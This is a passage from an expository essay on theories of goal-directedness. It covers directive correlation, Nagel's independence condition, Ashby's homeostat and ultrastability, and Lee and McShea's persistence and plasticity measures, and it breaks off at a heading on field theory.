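A system can therefore be purposeful without visibly recovering from errors. An observer who looked only for departures and returns would judge the clumsier regulator more purposeful, because it has more errors to recover from. To detect the better regulator's purpose, the observer has to record the disturbance and the response as well as the outcome. The cow's heat production rises when the air turns cold, and if an experimenter prevented the rise, its blood would cool. Directive correlation depends on what would have happened if the response had not matched the disturbance. Its advantage over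 a definition based on visible persistence is that it applies whether or not an error appears.

### Braithwaite and Nagel

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite developed a simpler version, focused on plasticity, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He defined a system's variancy, for a given initial state, as the list of sets of outside conditions under which it would reach the goal. The behaviour is plastic if the list has more than one entry. The archer who adjusts to all three winds has a variancy with three entries, while the one who always aims at the centre of the ordinary target has a variancy with only one.

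Variancy is easier to count than directive correlation, but it doesn't measure whether the response matches the circumstances. Enlarging the target would also raise the second archer's variancy to three, although she still doesn't adjust for the wind. The marble in its bowl has a very large variancy.

Goals that a system never reaches are a further difficulty. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports that the philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories because an observer assigns the goal after watching similar systems reach it. Israel Scheffler, whose objection to the 1943 theory also concerned missing goals, imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the cat need not reach its goal, its crouching seems to fit the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse.

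We would naturally ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, but directive correlation also suggests a test that doesn't require one. An experimenter could play scratching noises behind a different hole, then birdsong from a nearby bush, and see whether the cat moves to either place. If its position follows the signs of mice but not those of birds, mice are the better hypothesis, even if it never catches one.

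This works well as evidence, but it does not fix the definition. Condition 2 requires matched pairs to lead to the end, and an unlucky cat's do not. If it required only that they would lead there under suitable conditions, we would have to say which conditions are suitable without simply meaning those in which the cat succeeds. Tugby argues that the obvious definitions in terms of what would happen either face counterexamples or become vacuous. The patient whose hand swings further and further past the glass is an even harder case, because the corrections themselves prevent success.

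Ernest Nagel gave the idea its most careful philosophical form, first in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and then in his 1977 lectures. In the lectures he compared three views of goals. On the intentional view, a process has a goal if it comes from an intention or something enough like one. On the program view, which the biologist Ernst Mayr held, a coded set of instructions must control the process. Nagel defended what he called the system-property view, on which having a goal depends on how a system's parts are organised.

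Nagel objected to the other views mostly with examples. Okasha reports that Nagel could find nothing in a tadpole's genetic material that resembles a desire to become a frog, yet was sure that the tadpole's development was goal-directed. Nagel did not count the knee-jerk reflex as goal-directed, although it is programmed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, says this was because the reflex lacks persistence. Nagel also argued that people judge behaviour to be goal-directed without being able to inspect any program. Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agreed, but Okasha does not.

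Nagel holds that a goal-directed process is plastic and persistent, and that the variables controlling it are independent over their normal range. In his simplified account of the water content of the blood, the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. If someone drinks an extra 500 millilitres, the kidneys could remove an extra 500, or they could remove an extra 300 while the muscles release 200 less. The process is plastic because either adjustment would restore the balance. It is persistent because the adjustments follow whenever drinking or sweating disturbs that balance.

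As in the earlier theories, it does not matter how the system came to be organised in this way. Nagel also did not think that goals add anything mysterious to nature. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby calls him a reductionist because he thought that one could describe all such systems in mechanical terms. Nagel's larger aim was to show that goal-based explanations in biology have much the same structure as explanations in physics.

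### The marble and the independence condition

The marble meets the three conditions for directive correlation. The coenetic variable is a push to the left or to the right. A push to the left displaces the marble to the left, and the slope of the bowl then forces it back to the right. A push to the right has the opposite effects. In both cases the displacement and the force together bring the marble to the bottom, whereas a mismatched pair, such as a marble on the left with a force to the left, would not. If meeting these conditions is enough to have a goal, then nearly everything that settles into a stable state has a goal.

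Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables to be "orthogonal", or independent, an idea he took from Sommerhoff. Two variables are independent if, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment. In the archery table, this means that every cell has to be physically possible. For example, the archer would miss if she aimed left in a wind from the right, but she could still aim that way. Her habit of choosing the correct aim therefore needs explaining.

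The marble's position on the side of the bowl determines the force along the slope. Given gravity and that bowl, the force can't point left when the marble is on the left. Because such mismatched combinations of position and force are impossible, the condition excludes the marble.

In the thermostat example, the circumstance is how fast the house is losing heat, and the response is whether the furnace is on. If someone cuts the wire to the thermostat, the furnace can be on during a heatwave or off during a frost. When the wire is reconnected, only matched combinations of heat loss and furnace state occur, apart from short delays, so the thermostat meets Sommerhoff's condition.

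*Final models* (2023) describes a similar pattern in statistical terms. The weather and the heating are causally independent, so at first they are also statistically independent. Once someone uses the heating to keep warm, the two become dependent, because the heating is on only when the weather is bad. Heating on a sunny day would count against this explanation. If the person cared only about the electricity bill, the heating would depend on the bill instead. The pattern of dependence can therefore help an observer infer the goal, as long as the two variables could have varied separately.

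**The water content of the blood.** The circumstance is how much water someone has drunk or sweated out, and the response is how much the kidneys remove. These are closely matched in a healthy person, but they still meet the independence condition if we ignore the match that the healthy system itself creates, because mismatched combinations are possible. In people with diabetes insipidus, for example, the kidneys pass large amounts of water even during dehydration.

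That proviso was Nagel's answer to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. If deflecting and restoring forces had to be independent while a system was working, no successful system would qualify, because success consists in balancing them. Nagel therefore required the forces to be independent apart from the balance that the system brings about. Bedau quotes Nagel's example of the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

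The condition has so far given the answers most people want, but the marble can be disconnected too. Bedau suggests shattering the bowl or slicing off its sides, after which displacing the marble no longer produces a restoring force. Turning the bowl upside down and putting the marble on top even produces the mismatch. A marble displaced to the left is then pushed further left and rolls away, much as a thermostat wired backwards heats a house that is already hot.

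The condition does not explain why the bowl is part of the fixed background and the governor's linkage is not, even if, as a defender might say, breaking the bowl destroys the system while disconnecting a governor only interrupts it. Once we have specified the structure, the laws of nature determine the response in both cases. Whether the mismatched cells count as possible therefore depends on how much of the structure we allow to vary.

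Other versions of the condition run into trouble with slightly more complicated pendulums, as Bedau shows:

- *At least two independent variables must govern the system.* This excludes a simple pendulum. But a pendulum hanging from a rubber band also depends on the temperature, which changes the length of the band, and nobody thinks that this gives it a goal.
- *There must be two independent restoring forces.* A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has both gravity and magnetism to bring it back.
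- *The restoring forces must also be coordinated.* This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the blood as well. The kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.
- *The link between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct.* Bedau hangs a pendulum from a balloon, adds an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. It is complicated and indirect, and still a pendulum.

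Taylor's towed torpedo is another counterexample. The torpedo's heading follows the ship while a wire connects them, but without the wire it could point in any direction whatever the ship did. The independence condition therefore applies to the towing wire in the same way as to a thermostat's wire, although the towing wire pulls the torpedo round and the thermostat's wire carries a signal.

Nagel was willing to say that independence also depends on which laws people know. Suppes quotes his remark that physicists before Newton regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each body sought its natural place. Later physicists reclassified them. Nagel thought it an open question whether the line between systems with goals and systems without them always has an objective basis. This is awkward for a theory that was supposed to make purpose a property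 of the system, because a falling stone did not change when physicists learned new laws. It would be better to say that independence depends on the true laws, and that people can be wrong about it, though the problem of separating laws from structure would remain.

The independence condition probably does pick out a noteworthy kind of match, one that a particular arrangement of the parts creates and a different arrangement would have spoiled. This explains why the governor seems more purposeful than the marble. But the distinction is a matter of degree and depends on how the system is described, and it does not give the sharp boundary that Nagel wanted.

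One could drop the boundary and count the marble as goal-directed. Nagel refused, because he thought that almost every process would then qualify and the term would distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a faulty system may hold just as firmly to the wrong state, which would then be its goal. If a bent contact made a thermostat keep a house at 35 degrees, 35 degrees would be its goal and nobody could call it broken. Bedau thinks the marble isn't goal-directed because its behaviour is of no value to anything. Ashby was willing to count even a pendulum, so he had less reason to look for something the marble lacks. Another 1961 entry in *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* concerns how to get from simple equilibrium to directive correlation.

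## Adaptation as stability: Ashby and the homeostat

Ashby counts pendulums among the things with goals, although Nagel took care to exclude them. Whichever way someone pulls a pendulum, a force draws it back, so Ashby suggests that a medieval scientist would have said "the pendulum seeks the centre". He doesn't object to this description as long as nobody reads any metaphysics into it. For him, goal-seeking is just the way any stable system responds to a displacement with a matching return.

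He separately claims that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the quantities on which an animal's life depends within the limits its body can stand. Only this claim concerns survival. A pendulum seeks the centre, but it isn't adapted to anything, because holding it to one side does it no harm.

### Stability and survival

To test for stability, an observer picks some variables and marks out a region of their possible values. The system is stable if it never leaves that region after starting from any point in it. It need not settle at one point, so a frictionless pendulum that swings forever between the same two points is stable. The result also depends on what the observer measures. A square card balanced on one edge falls over if someone pushes its face, but in theory it is stable against a push along the edge. Ashby concludes that stability is not a property of a material body as such. Neither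 is a goal in his first sense, because it depends on the variables and region the observer chooses.

Ashby also answers McDougall's point about obstacles. A stable system may have to take a roundabout course to its resting state because the shapes of its parts block the direct one. One variable then moves away from its final value, stays there while another changes, and comes back. An onlooker who thought the machine was alive might admire its foresight, and Ashby finds both that description and the mechanical one reasonable. This makes the marble and the guinea pig look only a little more alike, because the machine's detour depends on parts that were there all along, whereas the guinea pig can go round a plank that someone has just put down.

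In the 1960 second edition of his book, Ashby went further, writing that all isolated systems with fixed laws move toward equilibrium. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* quotes the passage and calls it an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all the states open to them. A frictionless double pendulum is one example. If Ashby had been right, every isolated system would seek some goal, the result Nagel wanted to avoid.

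For Ashby, survival depends on only some of an animal's variables. A man is little affected if his hair goes from four inches long to one, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby calls quantities like blood pressure *essential variables*. They are closely linked. When a rat's heart stops, its breathing soon stops too, its temperature falls to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An experimenter who knew no physiology could still find these variables by making a large change in each quantity and watching what followed. Most of the changes would fade, but the few made to essential variables would lead to deviations that grew until the animal had turned into something very different.

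Blood glucose is one of Ashby's main examples. Its concentration should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and below that range the tissues run short of their chief fuel. When it drops below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose. The animal also gets hungry and eats. When the concentration rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys also pass some into the urine.

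Some regulation of this kind takes place partly outside the body. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, but a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river. Ashby sees no difference in principle between the two, and considers the antelope's journey adaptive for the same reason as the adrenaline.

Adaptive behaviour, then, is the behaviour of a stable system whose region of stability is the one in which all the essential variables are within their limits. A dead rat is also a stable system, since it returns to room temperature after being warmed or chilled. By the first claim, it seeks room temperature. Only the claim about adaptation gives a reason to say that something has gone wrong, because that temperature is outside the rat's limits. The same reasoning helps with Bedau's complaint that a thermostat stuck at 35 degrees would simply have 35 degrees as its goal.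 An animal whose glucose settled at 0.3 per cent would be stable but badly adapted.

The definition leaves out much of what people call purpose. Ashby asks whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than his victim. He finds the question hard, answers it only for simple organisms, and sets aside behaviour that serves the species rather than the individual. The definition therefore doesn't cover a bird that wears itself out feeding its chicks, though the bird surely has a purpose.

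### Ultrastability

Natural selection can explain an inborn reflex such as coughing, but a kitten's behaviour near a fire is harder to explain. The kitten may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it, but a grown cat sits where the warmth is moderate and moves closer when the fire burns low. Ashby wanted to know how a mechanism with fixed laws could change for the better in this way. He ruled out saying that the cat moves because it will benefit later, since that would assume what he was trying to explain.

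His solution is easiest to follow in an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer. A rat stood on a metal grid that gave it shocks until it pressed a pedal. The rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the grid, and sooner or later it pressed the pedal. After about ten trials it usually went straight there. Ashby's analysis has these ingredients:

- **Main variables** are the quantities whose behaviour the observer is trying to follow, such as the rat's movements, the voltage on the grid and the excitation in its skin and brain.
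- **Step-functions** are quantities that hold one value for a time and then jump to another, as the resistance of a fuse does when it blows. Ashby supposes that the rat's brain contains many of them, and that they determine which movements follow from which excitations.
- **Critical states** are the conditions under which a step-function jumps. For the fuse, this is a certain current. For the rat, it is the high level of excitation that the shocks produce.

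The process then runs as follows:

1. With the step-functions at their present values, the rat has one way of responding to shocks. Say it bites the grid.
2. Biting does not stop the current, so the excitation reaches a critical state.
3. A step-function jumps, and the rat now responds differently. Say it jumps.
4. Jumping doesn't stop the current either, so another step-function changes, and so on.
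5. Eventually a change makes the rat press the pedal. The current stops and the excitation falls. Since there are no more critical states, there are no more changes, and the rat keeps this way of responding.

The system replaces a response that fails and keeps one that works, without comparing responses or predicting which will succeed. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable* and compared the process to natural selection. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) describes ultrastability as double feedback. One loop runs between the organism and its surroundings. The other runs from the essential variables to the settings that govern the first loop, and it changes those settings only when an essential variable goes out of bounds.

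Ashby admitted that there was almost no direct evidence for step-functions in living things, so he inferred them. Suppose a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Something must have held one value throughout the first day and another throughout the next morning. This inference is sound for a system with fixed laws, but it does not show that failure causes the jump between values. Ashby also had to assume that animals adapt by trial and error to reach that conclusion.

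### The homeostat

He also built a machine to check the reasoning. The University of Illinois Archives date its successful testing to March 1948, and Ashby showed it to other cyberneticians, including Wiener, at a conference in 1952.

The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. The angles of the magnets were the four main variables. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its own magnet's deviation, and this current passed through coils that pushed on their magnets. The settings on each connection determined how strongly the current pushed, and in which direction. With some settings, the magnets returned to the centre whenever someone displaced them, but with others, the effects of a small push grew as they went round the circuit, and the magnets swung further out.

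Ashby could adjust the connections by hand or let the machine adjust them through a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, with values taken from a published table of random numbers, so the four switches gave 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved on by one position. It moved again every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The switches served as step-functions, and the 45-degree angles as critical states.

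In one trial, Ashby connected a single unit to itself through its switch. When he pushed the magnet, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection so that any deviation grew, and the magnet swung past the critical angle. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three unstable settings before reaching a stable one.

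Ashby got similar results with two units acting on each other. After one reversal, the first new setting was stable, and after the next, the machine needed three changes to reach a stable setting. In the recording, pushing the second magnet up made the first go up before the first reversal, but down afterwards. Ashby had reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and the switch had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which cancelled his change.

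This is unimpressive as a search, because any negative setting would have stabilised the single unit. If about half the settings were negative, the machine should have needed two tries on average, and four or more about one time in eight. More interestingly, the machine ended up with a setting that suited the connection as Ashby had left it, although it had no component for detecting a reversal. The match between setting and connection also meets Nagel's independence condition better than the pendulum does, because the switch could have been in any of its positions whichever way round the connection was.

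After finishing the machine, Ashby tried some complications he had not thought of while building it. In one, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, the switches moved, and it settled again with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable once more, because the new settings were stable only with the fibre there. A system that adapts to a disturbance can therefore become unstable when the disturbance ends.

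### Persistence of an act and persistence of an end

An autopilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings that make it roll. If the plane rolls to the right, the autopilot rolls it back to the left. Ashby asks what would happen if a mechanic connected the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot would then increase every roll, and would persist in this "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but only until the roll was large enough to change the homeostat's settings.

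This comparison uses invented numbers. The plane starts with a roll of 4 degrees, and the reversed controls multiply the roll by 1.5 at each step. The ultrastable pilot moves to a new setting whenever the roll is over 15 degrees. Its next three settings multiply the roll by 1.8, 1.2 and 0.3.

| Step | Roll with ordinary pilot | Roll with ultrastable pilot | Setting of ultrastable pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
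| 0 | 4 | 4 | original |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | original |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | original |
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.5 | original |
| 4 | 20.3 | 20.3 | original |
| 5 | 30.4 | 36.5 | second |
| 6 | 45.6 | 43.7 | third |
| 7 | 68.3 | 13.1 | fourth |
| 8 | 102.5 | 3.9 | fourth |
| 9 | 153.8 | 1.2 | fourth |

At step 5 the ultrastable pilot is doing worse than the ordinary one. Its second setting differs from the original but is no better, which is how Ashby defines trial and error.

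The timing also matters. If the fourth setting had multiplied the roll by 0.5, the roll at step 7 would still have been about 22 degrees, and the pilot would have given up a setting that worked. This is why Ashby built a delay of a few seconds into the homeostat. A longer delay can be worse, because it gives a bad setting more time to do damage.

The two pilots differ in what persists. *Persistence of an act* means continuing to respond in the same way. *Persistence of an end* means continuing to return to the same condition, by whatever response brings it about. The ordinary pilot persists only in its act and loses the end, while the ultrastable pilot keeps the end by changing how it responds.

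The ordinary pilot's action is wrong only by the standard of the people who want the plane level, much as the torpedo that hit the noise-maker failed only by the navy's standard. By a purely behavioural test, level flight is no longer the pilot's end, because the plane moves away from level after every disturbance. The ultrastable pilot has a built-in limit of 15 degrees, and it stops its current way of acting when the plane exceeds that limit. The 1943 theory required a signal that the system was in the wrong state, and ultrastability adds a signal that the system is responding in the wrong way.

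Ashby found the same pattern in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. The zoologist H. S. Jennings directed a stream of carmine grains at one. At first it carried on as normal, then it bent to one side. When the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that draw in water, and then shrank into its tube. Eventually it broke loose and swam away. It gave up each act in turn but continued to avoid the grains.

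*Stentor* is a better example of a persistent end than of ultrastability. According to Jennings, the animal usually bends aside before it reverses the current, and it withdraws into its tube, where it cannot feed, only if both responses fail. In Ashby's kind of trial and error, no trial has any special relation to the one before. *Stentor*, by contrast, seems to follow a fixed sequence that starts with the response that takes the least effort, and natural selection could have produced that sequence without any random search by the animal.

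Judging a system's tenacity requires distinguishing its acts from its ends. The sparrows that rebuilt their nest in the same gutter kept both the same act and the same end, so counting their attempts would not show which one they were persisting in. The test is what a system does when its usual response keeps failing. An observer who counted every change of response as giving up would judge the ordinary autopilot to be the more tenacious of the two.

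Ashby points out that the contrast between stable and ultrastable systems disappears in a complete description. If the observer includes the positions of the four switches, the homeostat has eight variables and one unchanging set of laws. It then follows a long, jerky route to a resting state, with no separate acts to give up. The distinction depends on treating the switches separately from the magnets, and there is good reason to do so because a switch can stay in one position through many pushes and returns. But an observer must then decide which parts of the system count as settings in order to distinguish an act from an end.

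The end a system persists toward may also be less than its builder intended. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes a wheeled robot that changed its settings when it had too little light. In many of its stable solutions, the robot spun on the spot.

### How long the search takes

Ashby openly acknowledged the homeostat's failures. Some didn't trouble him, since he wanted to copy the living brain, including its faults. For example, the machine would do nothing to avoid a position that suddenly released a powerful spring, but animals walk into traps for much the same reason. Other failures were unlike those of animals. The homeostat succeeded all at once, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Adapting to a new environment also usually destroyed the homeostat's adaptation to the old one, while a child who learns two times three still remembers two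 times two.

The most serious problem was time. Suppose that any setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and that finding one takes a second on average. A single setting that suits *N* different environments has a chance of only one in 10 multiplied by itself *N* times, so the average search takes

*t* = 10ᴺ ÷ 10 seconds

Three environments take 100 seconds, which might be tolerable. Ten take about 32 years. Twenty take about 320 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe.

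Adding variables has a similar effect. Ashby imagined a system of 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second, and compared different ways of connecting them.

| How the variables become stable | Average time by calculation | Ashby's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) | about 8 minutes |
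| All independently, each keeping its success | about 11 seconds | about half a second |

His two shorter times are too low, apparently because he multiplied by the probability of one half when he should have divided by it. He also left out the wait for the slowest of the thousand variables in the case where they are independent. These mistakes don't affect his argument, because the gap between half an hour and 10²⁹¹ centuries is still large enough to support it.

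A fully connected system like the homeostat is in the first row. Every variable affects every other, so a change that suits one part upsets the rest, and all of them have to be right at the same time. Stable settings also become rarer as such a system grows. With only two variables whose effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of stability is one in four. Ashby tested larger systems with random numbers and concluded that the chance was probably small. The principle of ultrastability guarantees that a system will keep a stable setting once it has one, but not that it will find one soon enough to be useful.

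His remedy was to make the connections partial, so that some parts could settle and stay settled while others were still changing. The parts still need some connection to act together. For example, a learner driver can just about keep the car in the middle of the road, but trying to change gear sends it toward the pavement. An experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering, and still coordinate the two on a hill. Ashby spent the rest of the book on partially connected systems.

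This limits tenacity in practice. An ultrastable system might in principle keep pursuing an end through any number of failed acts, but an animal has limited time, and each failure may injure it. How long it can persist therefore depends partly on how its parts are connected.

### Who sets the limits

Ashby chose the limits within which the homeostat kept its magnets. He could have set the critical angle at 30 degrees instead of 45, or placed the limits so that the magnets settled to one side of the centre. He also considers an ultrastable machine that selects settings to keep its readings between 0 and 10. If its sensor converts some outside quantity *a* into the reading 5*a* − 20, the machine will keep *a* between 4 and 6. If someone changes the sensor so that the reading is 5*a* + 5, the machine will keep *a* between −1 and 1. A light-seeking machine with a red filter over its sensor will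 go to red places, and if someone swaps the filter for a green one, it will go to green places, even though its critical states are the same. Ashby concludes that whatever controls the link between the machine and the outside quantity also controls the goal.

In an animal, the genes set up most of this arrangement. Ashby lists six things that they must provide for an organism to be ultrastable, including the choice of essential variables. He thinks natural selection could have built up the arrangement gradually. A mutation that gave an animal a single step-function, which jumped when the animal was in distress, might slightly improve its chance of survival, and later mutations could add more step-functions.

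Neither the homeostat nor the animal chose its own limits, and the process works the same way whether an engineer or natural selection set the critical states. This seems to support the view that a goal's origin is irrelevant. But Ashby's own test for essential variables gives different results for the two. An animal dies if its glucose stays far enough below 0.06 per cent, whereas a magnet that stays past 45 degrees keeps the switch moving but does the homeostat no other harm. By that test, the angles of the magnets are not essential to the homeostat. The insulation on its wires probably is, but no part of the machine regulates it.

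Di Paolo raises a related difficulty. If an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, in what sense is it essential? Ashby had already given part of an answer in 1952, when he wrote that the critical states must lie inside the limits compatible with life. The body's response to low glucose, for instance, starts at about 0.07 per cent rather than 0.06. A variable can therefore reach a critical state, and make the animal change its behaviour, without passing the limits compatible with life.

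But then there are two lines, one where danger begins and one where behaviour changes, and they don't always coincide. Animals spit out strychnine because it is bitter, but have no defence against a tasteless poison. Ashby also describes a seven-year-old girl who was born unable to feel pain. As a small child she crawled over rocks until her hands and knees were raw, and her mother several times smelt burning and found her leaning against a hot stove. Burns were as dangerous to her as to any other child, but they did not make her change what she was doing.

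Whether she had the end of keeping her skin unburnt depends on what determines a system's ends. If the critical states do, she did not have that end, because no amount of burning made her move. If the body's survival needs do, she had it but lacked the means to pursue it. Ashby's wording supports both readings. By his first claim, a goal is just whatever the system settles into, so no goal could be inappropriate. But he also says that a system with badly placed critical states may seek "an inappropriate goal", which makes sense only if survival provides a separate standard.

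Some later critics think Ashby's view makes living things too much like his machine. Franchi's *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013) attributes to him the controversial view that homeostatic adaptation governs every aspect of life, and reads the homeostat as a model of life as heteronomous, or governed from outside. *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, a commentary on that article, accepts this reading of Ashby but rejects the theory, arguing that living beings are actively goal-directed. Another commentary, *Interpreting Ashby*, finds the heteronomous view in the second edition of Ashby's book but argues that the first allows the opposite view.

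The charge of passivity is the weaker part of this criticism. Keeping one quantity steady may take vigorous activity in others, as the antelope's journey shows, and *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* makes the point in its title. *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013) adds that we should distinguish the purposeless mechanism from the purposeful organism it models. This distinction seems to fit Ashby's method, since he wanted to explain purposeful behaviour with parts that have no purposes, but it doesn't settle whether the homeostat itself has an end.

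The objection that the limits come from outside is stronger, but it needs qualifying, because an animal's limits come from outside too. The relevant difference is what happens to the system when it crosses a limit. Natural selection can shift the glucose level at which an animal's adrenal glands respond, but that alone doesn't shift the level at which its tissues starve. An animal's critical states may therefore match or fail to match the conditions that will kill it. The homeostat's critical angle cannot be wrong in this way, because the machine's survival doesn't depend on where Ashby set it.

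If an engineer rewired the homeostat so that a magnet left beyond 45 degrees for a minute burned out the whole machine, the angles would pass Ashby's test for essential variables. Keeping them within range would be a derived purpose in origin, because the engineer chose it, but the machine's continued existence would depend on it, which on most accounts makes a purpose intrinsic. Bich and Arnellos (2012) would probably not accept this. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, they object that Ashby's framework deals with changes of state and leaves out production. An organism is precarious because it has to keep remaking the parts that do the regulating, whereas the rewired homeostat would only have to avoid destroying parts that someone else had made.

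## Persistence as a measurable quantity

Nagel wanted a sharp boundary between the governor and the marble but never found one. Several recent writers instead treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They ask how strongly a marble or a bacterium moves toward a goal rather than whether it has one.

### Scores for persistence and plasticity

The simplest measures come from Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Their formula for persistence is

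P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an entity makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the chance that a randomly moving entity would make such a move from the same place. An entity that always gets closer scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. On an open line R is 0.5, but walls change it. A bacterium at the edge of a dish will tend to move toward food in the middle simply because it can't go the other way. If every available move leads closer to the goal, R is 1 and the score is undefined.

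Plasticity is

Q = 1 ÷ S

where S is the slope of a line through zero, fitted to a graph of path length against starting distance. If every path is straight, S and Q are both 1. If paths are typically five times the direct distance, Q is 0.2. Lee and McShea chose directness because merely arriving proves little. In one or two dimensions, with no walls or repelling forces, even a random walker reaches the goal eventually.

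Suppose a guinea pig starts 4 metres from its nest, and an observer notes its distance after each move. For a single run, S is the path length divided by the starting distance.

| Run | Distances from nest (metres) | Good moves | Path length | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short retreats, long dashes | 4, 4.5, 2, 2.5, 0 | 2 of 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
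| Carried back once | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8 of 9 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The two scores match in the top row because the steps are equal in length. Each step away cancels one step closer, so the remaining steps add up to the starting distance, and both formulas reduce to the starting distance divided by the number of steps. The scores can differ when steps vary in length or the animal can move sideways.

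In the bottom row, someone picks up the guinea pig when it is 1 metre from home and puts it down 5 metres away, and it runs straight back. This is the only run in which anything interfered with the animal, so it ought to be the best evidence of persistence. But if the carry counts as a move, it lowers both scores. If the observer leaves it out, P is 1, as it would be if nobody had touched the animal. Lee and McShea accept that the nature and effect of the perturbation make no difference to their measure. It records how consistently something heads for the goal from wherever it is. Tenacity also depends on how large, varied and prolonged the perturbations are, but the formula includes none of these.

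### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a plate

Lee and McShea tried both formulas on *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel toward a higher concentration of a chemical that attracts them but that they cannot use as food. These bacteria swim in a straight line, tumble to face a random new direction, and swim again, going longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea took each bacterium's position every half second, ignored sideways movement, and divided the channel into bands so that conditions within each band were similar.

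A person also used one finger to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The finger moved along the lines of a 17 by 9 grid on the plate, with points about 2.5 centimetres apart. The person did this 40 times, always starting from the centre, with the source in a new place each time. On average, the person first felt the heat at a distance of 3.9 grid units.

| What they measured | Persistence | Plasticity |
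|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, most bands | about 0.04 | |
| Bacteria, goal line at position 300 | | 0.71 |
| Bacteria, goal line at position 100 | | 0.50 |
| Person, 1 to 4 units from the heat | 0.39 to 0.48 | |
| Person, 4 to 12 units from the heat | 0.09 to 0.26 | |
| Person, all runs | | 0.18 |

A persistence of 0.04 is a very slight bias. In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good, or 52.3 per cent. The person did much better close to the source, which fits the idea that goal-directedness varies by degree. But the person also scored above zero when too far away to feel any heat. Lee and McShea attribute this to the edges of the plate, which the person could see and tended to move away from to cover new ground. Beyond 12 units the scores ran from −0.24 to 1, but each band had at most 11 moves.

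From these results, Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse. They add a thought experiment in which one person zigzags toward a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of which bring them slightly closer. Another drifts at random but occasionally makes a long dash straight toward the goal. The second person resembles the guinea pig in the middle row above, and the arithmetic supports the conclusion.

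The data are weaker support. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the bacteria with the person because the set-ups were so different. The bacterial scores for persistence and plasticity also come from different groups. Persistence covers all the moves in the filtered tracks, but plasticity covers only bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was following them. This leaves out bacteria that wandered for a long time, which would have had the longest paths. Lee and McShea expect little distortion because they used medians, but a median can't correct for missing paths. This selection probably explains some of the gap between 0.04 and 0.71. The person's plasticity, however, is somewhat too low, because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line and the path in grid steps. Even a perfect route to a point on the diagonal would score only 0.71.

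The goal lines were arbitrary too. The concentration kept rising past position 300, so that position had no special significance for the bacteria. Moving the line to 100 lowered their plasticity from 0.71 to 0.50, even though they swam the same way.

Lee and McShea say that no score marks the point where goal-directedness begins, though they allow that someone may find one. They designed the formulas for systems that people already agree have goals. This restriction is needed because a marble sliding straight down a bowl of treacle would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, higher than the bacteria and the person.

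### Field theory

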